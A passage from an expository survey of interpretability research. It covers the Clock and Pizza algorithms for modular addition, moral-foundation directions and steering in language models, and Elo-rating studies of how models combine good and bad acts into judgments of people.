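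Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. The researchers suggest that some networks near the boundary may run Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

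### Pizza networks with Clock scores

Identifying an algorithm from its scores is less reliable than these results suggested. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examined how the neurons of constant-attention networks double the angle, and found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a trigonometric curve. Together the rectangles approximate the whole area, which is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). In the network the paper studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent.

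But when they fitted both formulas to this network's complete scores, Clock explained 98 per cent of the variance and Pizza 86 per cent, even though the network had no learned attention that could multiply its inputs. When they counted only the part of the scores that comes from absolute values, Pizza explained 99 per cent and Clock 85 per cent.

The explanation is a weaker signal at twice the frequency, which most neurons also carry. It adds a term proportional to

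−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest for opposite numbers, exactly where Pizza is weakest. If this term has a weight of 0.4, the four Pizza scores in the table change from 0.97, 0.71, 0.26 and 0 to 0.62, 0.71, 0.61 and 0.40. The scores now depend much less on the difference and look more like those of Clock. Zhong and colleagues had found circles that produce the same term, but thought them unimportant because the three main circles alone gave 99.7 per cent accuracy. They were right that the network hardly needs the extra circles to get its answers, but the circles can still change which formula fits the scores best.

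### Two algorithms or one

Clock and Pizza attracted attention because they seemed to contradict the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms. If the hypothesis is true, understanding one network helps researchers understand others. Two 2025 papers, which share some authors, argue in different ways that Clock and Pizza do not contradict the hypothesis.

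McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one replace a calculation with a large modulus by several with smaller ones. For example, 12 = 3 × 4, so one can add 9 and 6 modulo 12 by working with the moduli 3 and 4. The sum leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, and the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3.

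This doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but McCracken and colleagues say that networks do something similar. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to 0 on the circle with k = 17 responds nearly as strongly to 7 and 52, then to 14 and 45, and so on in steps of 7. It picks out a group of evenly spaced numbers, which the researchers call an approximate coset. Neurons on other circles pick out groups with different spacing. Each group narrows down the answer, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

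The theory predicts that a network needs only a few frequencies, and that their number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention all fit this pattern. The input to most first-layer neurons was also close to one wave in a plus one wave in b, and the researchers could often replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. Networks with one hidden layer that received each number as a separate input, without a learned embedding, did not fit the predicted frequency count. Their number of frequencies was about half the modulus.

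McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can be very different. They compare the circuits to two programs that explore a graph by breadth-first search, one using a queue and the other a linked list. Earlier researchers used "algorithm" for what a network does with a single frequency, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. They place the solution that the networks share at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves, rather than at his algorithmic level, which concerns how the system solves it. Two networks can share a solution in this sense and still use different procedures.

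Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the circuits are nearly the same and that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and plotted the inputs to each group for every pair a and b. The plot should be a circle if the network has already added the angles at this point, as in Clock, and a filled disc if it has averaged the embeddings, as in Pizza. They downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. Only a design that keeps the two embeddings separate and has no attention produced another shape, the surface of a doughnut.

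This is strong evidence that the published Clock network does not add angles by multiplication before its first layer of neurons, but weaker evidence that the networks are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the 2023 measures over every possible combination of inputs and answers, and found that neither measure always separates constant from learned attention. But the two groups still differed significantly on both, and the difference in gradient symmetricity was "very strong" on the paper's own scale. Some neurons in the learned-attention networks also had a term that depends directly on the sum a + b, which the researchers attribute to attention acting as a weak form of multiplication.

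They also suggest that all the networks approximate a single function, which takes the four coordinates of a and b to the two coordinates of their sum. That function is the pair of equations in step 2 of Clock, but it is also just modular addition written in terms of circles. Any network that starts from circular embeddings and adds correctly could fit this description, so two networks could share it and still work differently. The more specific finding about the disc is evidence about how the networks work.

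Later papers cite both sides. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, and McCracken and colleagues with unifying all known algorithms for addition.

### Sameness at a level of description

Both statements can be true if they concern different levels of description. Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers and have the same circular features. If McCracken and colleagues are right, they also share a general strategy. The idealised algorithms use different operations and produce different scores, but trained networks differ less than these algorithms do.

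Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that whether two networks share an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction. In one experiment they wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count the numbers. They built 100 networks for each program, all at least 96 per cent accurate, and measured the similarity of their internal representations on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks built from the same program were highly similar. The average similarity was 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. Two networks built from different sorting programs therefore follow the same method if "sorting" is a precise enough description, and different methods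 if the order of the steps matters.

Which level is useful depends on what someone wants to predict. An intact network always answers correctly whether it uses Clock or Pizza, so the difference between them doesn't help predict its answers, but it does help predict which answers will go wrong when only one circle remains.

The same applies to a moral rule. With a higher weight on consent, Rule A gave the same twelve verdicts as Rule B without containing a veto. "This network follows Rule B" could mean that Rule B predicts the network's verdicts, that it also predicts the scores behind them, or that the network contains a step in which consent blocks the effect of harm. These claims need different evidence, so a researcher who reports a rule has to say which claim they mean and which range of cases it covers.

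## Directions for moral foundations in language models, and what dilemmas add

Nobody has yet found a formula for a language model's moral verdicts like the ones for the small addition networks, so researchers tend to start with the features. Two studies from 2026 look for features taken from Moral Foundations Theory, and one also examines texts in which two of these features conflict.

Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in moral psychology, holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. It groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. A rival account, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, traces all moral judgment to perceived harm. Both theories describe how people judge,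 not which acts are wrong. Two people can both care about suffering and respect authority but still disagree about whether a nurse may break a hospital rule to relieve a patient's pain.

### Directions from one-sentence scenes

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five original foundations in 14 language models, up from two in the paper's first version. The 14 are seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow requests.

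The researchers started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes that psychologists wrote to illustrate one foundation each. In one care scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. The researchers used a language model to expand the set to about 200 scenes per category, 1,325 in all. People rated the acts in the new scenes about as wrong as those in the originals, with averages of 3.31 and 3.45 on a five-point scale. A further category, social norms, contains scenes about convention rather than morality and serves as the baseline.

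Yu and colleagues computed a care direction by averaging the last-token hidden states for care scenes, subtracting the same average for social-norm scenes, and scaling the result to length 1. They did this for every foundation at every layer.

A direction built this way might detect only the style of the scenes, so the researchers tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They projected each post's hidden state onto the direction and compared the scores of posts about the foundation with those of non-moral posts. They measured separation as the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's, in within-group standard deviations. At the best layer of each base model, this distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71.

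These directions separate the posts only modestly better than chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest directions, a random post about a foundation scored higher than a random non-moral post about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For loyalty, the median across the base models was 56 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the separation because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

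All seven base models showed some separation for all five foundations, which suggests that the directions emerge from predicting text and not from later training in good behaviour. The effect of that later training varied by model. For example, it sharpened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Five foundations or three groups

A care direction that starts from a social-norm baseline contains whatever distinguishes care scenes from conventional ones, including any general signal that a scene involves a moral issue. Five such directions could all separate moral text from other text without separating the foundations from each other. Yu and colleagues therefore also built directions that contrast one foundation with another, and measured how well these separated the posts.

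Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27. In 12 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory pairs it with care. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its distance from authority was 0.82, while the distance between loyalty and authority was 0.07. The foundations fell roughly into three groups: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness, loyalty and authority together. The researchers suggest that training that rewards compliance may have drawn the last three together, and they warn against treating the result as a test of how human morality works.

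They nevertheless conclude that the models separate moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions" and that this supports pluralist theories over theories based on harm alone. Their results are evidence against a single moral dimension in the models, since care and sanctity are separate from the other foundations almost everywhere, but they are much weaker evidence for a division into five. Even a model with five clean directions could follow a rule that ignores four of them.

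### What the sparse features respond to

For four of the models, Yu and colleagues also used existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each foundation, they picked the ten SAE vectors closest in direction to the foundation's own vector. GPT-5.1 then proposed names for the vectors, and five people who knew the theory checked the names and corrected about 8 per cent of them.

Some vectors correspond to recognisable parts of a foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one vector near the care direction responds to descriptions of extreme physical suffering, and another responds to emotional distress. Other vectors are less closely related to morality. One near the authority direction responds to the word "assistant" in job titles, and one near the fairness direction responds to discussions of the strength of evidence in medical studies. The foundation directions therefore seem to contain subject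 matter as well as moral concern. The researchers found no vector they could confidently assign to loyalty, which they attribute to a small sample of texts. They treat the names as descriptions and rely on steering for evidence of causal influence.

### Steering a questionnaire

To test whether the directions affect a model's output, Yu and colleagues gave each model MFQ-2, a questionnaire that measures how much people endorse each foundation on a five-point scale. While the model processed a question, they added a foundation direction to the hidden state at the last token. They varied the size of the addition from −20 to +20 per cent of the hidden state's usual length, and recorded the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

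In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, at least one layer gave a nearly linear response, in which adding the direction raised the rating for that foundation and subtracting it lowered the rating. The size of the effect varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.41 in the base version and 1.42 in the instruct version, so adding the direction at the maximum strength of 0.2 raised the instruct model's rating by 0.28 points. For Mistral-7B, the slopes were 0.13 and 2.62, so the maximum increases were 0.03 points in the base version and 0.52 in the instruct version. In the Qwen models, the base versions were instead two to four times as responsive as the instruct versions.

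The response to steering also varied by foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the authority rating responded less than a fifth as strongly as the care rating. Steering with the sum of a foundation's ten SAE vectors worked better than steering with the foundation direction itself in 17 of 20 comparisons. Steering with the foundation directions reduced general ability only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

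This is good evidence that the directions influence the ratings, but weaker evidence that each direction specifically influences its own foundation. The main test scores each direction only on the matching foundation, so a direction that raised all of a model's ratings would also pass.

A smaller study, *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026), found something close to that. It gave an older version of the questionnaire to six other models. Steering with a vector from a single pair of prompts at a fixed middle layer flattened the whole profile of ratings and didn't move any single foundation by itself. Three of the six models also failed the questionnaire's attention check, two items that catch people who answer without reading. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, passed with a probability of 99 per cent, but this dropped to 30 per cent when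 the researchers reversed the numbering of the answers, which suggests that it was responding more to the digits than to their meaning. Yu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of scenes and chose the best layer for each foundation, so their directions are probably much cleaner, but their ratings also come from the probabilities of digits.

Their best reply to this worry is an experiment with a different direction. They subtracted the average hidden state for authority scenes from the average for care scenes, so that adding the result pushes a model from authority towards care. They then measured answers to a questionnaire about general values, such as tradition, conformity and benevolence, whose scoring corrects for a tendency to rate everything high or low. Psychologists have found that people who stress care over authority also tend to put benevolence above conformity, and the models'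 answers shifted as expected in 64 of 84 cases. Answers to a single question about political views did so in only 4 of 14. Directions built from short scenes thus carried over to Reddit posts and to two questionnaires based on different theories, which is hard to explain by vocabulary alone.

### Why steering one foundation leaves the trade-off open

A steering slope measures how strongly a rating responds to a push. It does not measure how a model would decide between two foundations that support opposite verdicts. Suppose two models both give care an average rating of 4 and authority a rating of 3, and both have a slope of 1.42 for care. Steering moves the care rating between 3.72 and 4.28 in each of them. Now suppose the models apply different rules to the nurse who breaks a hospital rule:

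- The first model approves if its rating for care is higher than its rating for authority.
- The second model approves only if its rating for authority is below 2.

At every steering strength, the first model approves of the nurse and the second disapproves, because the first weighs the two concerns against each other while the second in effect lets authority override the other concern. They still give identical questionnaire answers at every strength, since each item belongs to one foundation and none requires a verdict on a case like the nurse's.

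The care–authority direction comes closest to a trade-off, but Yu and colleagues built the opposition into it by subtracting one average from the other. If a push along it strengthens care and weakens authority, that results from how they made the direction and doesn't show how much suffering a model would accept before it approved of disobedience. They don't claim to have measured this. They conclude that the directions are distinct, that they consist of more specific features, and that intervening on them changes moral ratings and related values in predictable ways. In Dietrich and List's framework, these conclusions concern which properties a theory counts and don't specify the weighing relation.

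### Six probes and what they share

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied moral conflict more directly, starting with a separate probe for each of six foundations, including liberty. The study used three base models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The paper sometimes calls a foundation a "framework", but the word does not refer to an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. This distinction also matters for probes trained on data named after such theories.

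A language model generated 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation. One sentence in each pair expressed the foundation, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 pairs to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, then tested it on the remaining 8. Every probe reached 100 per cent accuracy at some layer. But with only 16 test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent, and Reblitz-Richardson bases the argument on the directions of the probes instead.

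A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds the results. The weights form a vector that points from neutral text towards text about the foundation. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The model would have a single detector for moral content if all six probes pointed the same way, and nothing would connect the foundations if they were all at right angles. At layer 7 of the smaller OLMo-2, the average cosine was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson calls this intermediate pattern "integration" and describes it as the precondition for moral reasoning.

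For comparison, the study trained six probes in the same way for non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality of style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, so they were almost exactly at right angles. When six non-moral probes shared one pool of neutral sentences, instead of each having a matched set, their average cosine rose to 0.53. Any set of directions with a common baseline will therefore look related, and the main directions of Yu and colleagues all share the social-norm baseline.

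The matched sentences make the 0.26 more credible, but they don't show what the six foundations have in common. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part could be emotion, since the study did not include emotional but non-moral concepts. The six non-moral concepts are also largely unrelated, so there was no particular reason to expect them to share a direction.

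Like Yu and colleagues, Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations, but the statistical test could not have confirmed one. Six foundations can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the hidden states of moral sentences without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. So although the foundations are easy to read out, they are not the main way the sentences differ.

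### Projecting a dilemma onto its two foundations

Six foundations make 15 pairs, and Reblitz-Richardson collected 20 short dilemmas for each pair. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. Each dilemma again had a matched neutral sentence, and Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe for each pair to tell the dilemmas from the neutral sentences. The 15 probes' best accuracies averaged 94.2 per cent, with about four dilemmas per pair held out for testing.

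The study then asked how far each dilemma direction consists of the directions for its two foundations. Let A and B be the two foundation directions and D the dilemma direction, all of length 1. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the plane that contains A and B.
2. Find the part of D that lies in this plane.
3. Square its length. The result is the projection score S.

If p is the cosine between D and A, q the cosine between D and B, and c the cosine between A and B, then

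S = (p² + q² − 2pqc) / (1 − c²).

The score is 1 if D is entirely a mixture of A and B, and 0 if D is at right angles to both. A random direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.001.

Scoring above 0.001 is too easy a standard, because all moral directions share a common part. A care–authority dilemma would score above 0.001 even on unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also projected each dilemma onto pairs of foundations that the dilemma did not involve. For a care–authority dilemma, these are the six possible pairs of fairness, loyalty, sanctity and liberty.

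| Plane | Score at peak layer | Average over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma's own two foundations | 0.118 | 0.091 |
| Two other foundations | 0.044 | 0.039 |

The 2.7-fold result is the ratio of the peak scores, 0.118 / 0.044. Reblitz-Richardson notes that picking the highest layer for each dilemma biases the peak upward, and offers the averages over all layers, whose ratio is 2.3, as the unbiased comparison. The advantage appears at every layer and in the other two models. In a further check that supports the result, dilemma directions that share a foundation, such as care–fairness and care–loyalty, had an average cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for those that share none.

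So the dilemma directions reflect which two foundations are involved, but the score is small. If D has the same cosine with A and B, and A and B have a cosine of 0.26 with each other, a score of 0.118 requires a cosine of only 0.27. The foundation directions are already about that similar to one another. The cosines the paper lists for layer 7 imply that the sanctity direction scores 0.12 on the plane of care and authority, though sanctity is not considered a mixture of the two. The evidence for composition is therefore the difference in scores between matching and non-matching foundations, not the size of the score.

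About 88 per cent of a dilemma direction's squared length lies outside the plane of its two foundations, and adding the other four foundations explains little more. In the abstract, Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remainder as encoding the conflict itself, such as the framing of a trade-off. In the analysis of how the directions cluster, Reblitz-Richardson also suggests that much of it reflects style, because the dilemmas are small narratives and the foundation sentences are plain statements. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A further test could add narratives that involve both foundations without a conflict, such as one about a nurse who breaks the protocol and causes the patient more pain. If the direction for these narratives matched the dilemma direction, the remainder would not encode conflict.

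### Composing representations and weighing considerations

The projection score concerns composition, which is how a network builds its representation of something complex from representations of the parts. This is different from weighing considerations, where the network uses the strength of each side to reach a verdict. For example, a direction that detects reports of football matches between Brazil and Germany might draw equally on a direction for Brazil and one for Germany, but it would not indicate who won.

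The dilemma probes are detectors of this kind. They learned to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, and their training data contain no verdicts. Every care–authority dilemma involves both care and authority, so a good detector can add the two signals together. A rule that weighs them has to set one against the other, because in the nurse's case care speaks for the act and authority against it. In the following example, the numbers give the strength of each consideration:

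| Case | Care | Authority | Detector: care + authority | Weighing: care − authority | Veto: any breach of authority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great pain, minor rule | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2, permissible | wrong |
| Slight pain, important rule | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2, wrong | wrong |

The detector gives both cases the same score, although the weighing rule gives them opposite verdicts. The detector would also be the same in a network that followed the veto rule. Its equal weights on care and authority are for recognising a kind of text, and they don't measure how much each consideration counts towards a verdict.

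Reblitz-Richardson draws a stronger conclusion from the balance between the two foundations. On a scale where 0.5 is meant to indicate equal contributions, the average was 0.486, and 14 of the 15 dilemmas fell between 0.40 and 0.58. (The method assigns whatever the two foundations share to the one listed first, so equal cosines would give a value somewhat above 0.5.) Reblitz-Richardson argues that if the models always put care before authority, the projections should lean heavily towards care. Since they don't, the paper concludes that the models represent the conflict itself and not a judgment that already resolves it, and calls this "understanding before choice".

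The balance does count against the possibility that a model discards the losing side of a dilemma as it processes the text. Information about both foundations remains readable in every layer, so later processing can use it. But a model could keep this information and also represent a verdict in another direction, which a probe for dilemmas would not necessarily detect. The study did not measure choices, so it can't establish that understanding comes before them.

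It also does not establish that the models use the dilemma directions. Reblitz-Richardson ran preliminary causal checks in the larger OLMo-2, but only on the directions for single foundations. Removing a foundation's direction disturbed the model's continuations of text about that foundation more than its continuations of other text. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, which grew with the amount added. The paper does not treat the checks as proof, because they did not compare these directions with random ones and the largest effects came from additions far outside the normal range.

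The argument that moral reasoning requires structured representation is strongest when it is about separation. A network that represented only "something moral is at stake" could not weigh care against authority, because it could not distinguish them. The study shows that the models meet this condition, since the foundations have distinct directions and traces of both conflicting foundations survive in a dilemma. It is less clear why the directions must also overlap. Rules A and B could combine harm, intent and consent even though these were three separate numbers with nothing in common. Meeting the condition also doesn't favour any particular way of combining the foundations, since a rule that gives authority a veto depends on the distinction between care and authority just as much as a rule that weighs them.

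## Measuring a combination rule from choices: ten models judge people by two acts

The studies of moral foundations found features inside language models but recorded no verdicts on cases where those features conflict. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 29,134 verdicts and tried to infer the combination rule from them, without examining the models' internals. They asked how a model judges a person who has done two things, such as a friend who lied once but also helped. If the model simply adds up the acts, its judgments of each act alone should predict its judgment of the person.

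### Rating acts and people

The study started from 229 descriptions of single acts, such as "A person who enforced a rule." Most came from published collections of moral scenarios, and the researchers added 80 acts of extreme virtue or wrongdoing. Each act belongs to one of the five original moral foundations. A model read two descriptions at a time and had to choose the morally better person, and ties were not allowed.

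The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess players. Every act starts at 1000. When act i meets act j, their current ratings give i an expected score of

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

After the choice, the rating of i changes by 32(S − p), where S is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost, and the rating of j changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If both acts are rated 1000, the winner gains 16 points. An act rated 1200 has an expected score p of 0.76 against one rated 1000, so it gains 8 points if it wins and drops 24 if it loses. Each model made about 1,713 choices of this kind, or roughly 15 comparisons per act.

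The researchers built profiles of people who had each done two acts. They first had a language model label each act as an extreme wrong, a minor wrong, neutral, a minor virtue or an extreme virtue. Three people labelled the same acts independently, and their median label matched the model's for 90 per cent of the acts. The researchers then drew one act at random for each foundation at each of the four non-neutral levels, which gave 20 acts. Pairing each act with every act from a different foundation produced 160 profiles. In one, a person pulled a stranger and an infant from a burning vehicle, and also had drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. In another, a person gave a homeless person a spare sandwich and enforced a rule.

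Each model compared 1,200 pairs of profiles, and the same formula gave each profile a rating. The ten models, from nine providers, included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How well the sum predicts the ratings

For each model, Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 160 profiles:

E(profile) = β · [E(act 1) + E(act 2)] + α + ε.

Here E is an Elo rating, β is the slope, α is a constant and ε is the part of the profile's rating that the line doesn't predict. On average, the sum of the two act ratings explained 73 per cent of the variance in profile ratings, ranging from 56 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80 per cent for Qwen3.5-Flash. The average slope was 0.862, so a profile whose act ratings sum to 100 points more tends to have a rating about 86 points higher.

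The rating procedure, rather than the models, could be what pushes the slope below 1. To check, the researchers simulated a judge for each model that adds perfectly. The judge took the model's act ratings as the true values, summed the two values in each profile, and always chose the profile with the higher total. They ran each judge through both stages of the experiment on ten new schedules of comparisons. The slope would be 1 if the procedure caused no distortion, but it averaged 0.973. Correcting for this distortion raises the models' average slope to 0.889, and all ten slopes stay below 1.

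The simulated judge always makes the same choice for a given pair, though, while a real model may not. Random error in the act ratings also flattens a fitted line, even if the judge combines the two acts by adding. The researchers therefore describe the corrected slopes as compression on their Elo scales, not as a measurement of a weight in the models' rule.

### Why a good fit does not identify addition

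The figure of 73 per cent doesn't show that the models mostly add, because a judge who never adds can produce nearly the same figure. Suppose the four levels of act have the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a judge rates each person only by the worse of their two acts. A person with one minor wrong then gets the same rating whether the other act was handing over a sandwich or running into a fire. Yet across the 16 ordered pairs of levels, the judge's ratings correlate at 0.85 with the sum of the two values, so the sum explains 72 per cent of their variance. The fit is good because people whose acts have a higher total also tend to have a less bad worst act. A judge who looked only at the better act would produce the same figure.

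Ratings based on about 15 comparisons are noisy, so even a model that did add would fall short of 100 per cent. A shortfall alone therefore doesn't show that a model isn't adding.

Zhang and colleagues take the general point from work on human judges half a century earlier. In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, how wrong it would be to do two things, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. A model that averaged the two acts correlated with the students' ratings at 0.94 in one experiment and 0.95 in another. Birnbaum warned that any model in which the rating rises and falls with how wrong each act is would do about as well. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) used two sets of hypothetical data to show that an incorrect model can even have a higher correlation than the correct one.

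He therefore tested the deviations from the model. If people add the acts, or average them with constant weights, replacing one act with a worse one should lower the rating by the same amount whatever the other act is. In the experiment with 100 students and 25 pairs of acts, changing the first act changed the rating more when the second act was mild than when it was serious. This pattern appeared in the individual ratings of 85 of the 100 students.

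The lines still spread apart after Birnbaum dropped the pairs containing either of the two worst acts, relabelled the scale in the second experiment to leave more room at the bottom, and rescaled the answers mathematically. These checks were needed because the rating scale itself could have caused the spread, since students who had already rated one act near the bottom had little room to go lower.

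He proposed a "range model", in which the difference between the two acts also matters:

rating = w·s₁ + (1 − w)·s₂ + ω·|s₁ − s₂| / (s₁ + s₂).

The values s₁ and s₂ are the ratings of the single acts, where higher is better, and w is the weight of the first. The estimates of ω were −2.61 and −2.32, so the more the ratings of two acts differed, the further the pair's rating fell below their average. Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth was rated 8.79 and poisoning the dog 1.95. With equal weights, averaging predicts 5.37 for someone who did both. With ω at −2.5, the range model predicts about 3.8, which is much closer to the rating for poisoning the dog than to the rating for keeping the dime.

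Birnbaum's test rejected addition, and the range model had less than half the squared error of averaging. But he acknowledged that an average that gives worse acts more weight could explain similar data, and that existing results could not sharply separate this rule from the range model.

### Equal sums and unequal ratings

Zhang and colleagues also looked past the overall fit, using profiles whose acts add up to nearly the same total. If a model adds, such profiles should get nearly the same rating. The most informative comparison is between an extreme virtue paired with a minor wrong and two minor virtues:

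| Profiles | Mean sum of act ratings | Mean profile rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme virtue and minor wrong | 2119.0 | 1098.4 |
| Two minor virtues | 2120.1 | 1063.4 |

The sums differ by about 1 point, but the profile ratings differ by 35, with a 95 per cent interval from 24.5 to 43.0. All ten models rated the first group higher. The researchers call the gap an extremity premium, because the extreme act seems to count for more in a pair than its own rating implies. The effect is modest, since a 35-point lead under the Elo formula corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of comparisons. At the other end of the scale, two minor wrongs were rated above an extreme wrong paired with a minor virtue, though the sums there are less closely matched.

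The researchers tested whether the gap would disappear under other analyses. A straight line might be the wrong shape, so they replaced it with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data, and compared how far each group lay above or below it. The gap was 35.4 points. It was 40.1 when they compared only profiles whose sums in a given model were within 20 points of each other, and 36.9 when they regrouped the profiles by the human labels. In every version, the gap was positive for all ten models.

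Another concern is that Elo ratings compress differences at the extremes. An act that wins 15 comparisons against equally rated opponents gains 240 points, whether it is slightly or vastly better than them. In 24 of the 200 model-act combinations, the act won or lost every comparison, and 20 of these involved extreme acts. Removing the affected profiles increased the gap to 42.6.

This last check is reassuring about perfect records, but milder flattening could remain, and it would allow an additive explanation of the whole result. Suppose a model does add, but its values for extreme virtues are higher than their ratings show:

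| | Extreme virtue | Minor virtue | Minor wrong | Extreme virtue and minor wrong | Two minor virtues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rating | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Value the model adds | 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The measured sums are equal, but the model still prefers the first person. The spline can't correct for this because it bends the scale for the sum, not for each act. Distances between act ratings also may not reflect distances in value. Zhang and colleagues note that if a judge always chooses the higher-valued option, the choices reveal only the order of the values, not their scale. The result is therefore strong evidence against a rule that adds the measured act ratings, but it doesn't exclude a rule that adds a different set of values, in which extreme acts are worth more.

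Birnbaum's parallel lines would test that possibility better, because they don't depend on the ratings of the single acts. The 160 profiles contain the necessary combinations. For example, one could replace the sandwich with the rescue from the burning vehicle, both for a person who also enforced a rule and for a person who also drank during work hours. If the rule is addition, the rating should improve by the same amount in both cases, whatever the acts are worth, provided that equal steps in the profile ratings mean equal steps in judgment.

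The small number of acts also limits the finding. The intervals account for noise in the models' choices but treat the 20 acts as fixed, so they don't show how much the gap would change with a different 20. Each level also covers a wide range of acts. "Minor virtue", for example, includes both enforcing a rule and volunteering to treat contagious patients in a deadly epidemic.

Results for individual foundations are especially sensitive to which acts the researchers drew. Over all 229 acts, authority had the highest average rating in eight of the ten models. Among the 20 acts used in the profiles, it ranked near last, averaging 4.6 out of 5. The extreme wrong for authority is a member of the clergy sexually abusing children for years, while the extreme wrong for care is throwing a cat across a room. Profiles with a loyalty act were rated about 10 points above the fitted line, and profiles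 with a care act about 9 points below it. With only four acts per foundation, one can't tell whether these differences come from the foundations themselves or from the particular acts.

The models deviated from their own fitted lines in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.57 between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, had a gap of 38 points. The deviations are therefore unlikely to be just noise. Their similarity could come from a shared rule or from a shared distortion in the act ratings.

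### How people combine good and bad deeds

Twenty-five participants judged ten comparisons that the researchers had selected in advance. All ten models favoured the same profile in each comparison, but the participants were less united. In five comparisons, one person's acts had a much higher total, and participants agreed with the models in 91 per cent of choices. In the other five, one person had done something extremely virtuous and a minor wrong, the other had done two slightly virtuous things, and the totals were nearly equal. Participants agreed with the models in 62 per cent of these choices. A majority sided with the models on each of the five, but the interval around the 62 per cent figure runs from 49 to 76 per cent, which includes an even split.

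Earlier research on people suggests a different result. Riskey and Birnbaum mixed good and bad deeds in a 1974 experiment, and, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the worst deed dominated the judgment while good deeds compensated only partly. Someone who judges this way should be wary of the rescuer who drinks at work, since the other person has done nothing wrong. Birnbaum's students had judged only bad acts. Among bad acts the worse one is also the more extreme, so their ratings fit a rule that gives extra weight to bad acts and a rule that gives extra weight to extreme acts equally well. The two rules predict different judgments when an extremely good act is paired with a minor wrong, and in that comparison the models gave more weight to the extreme act.

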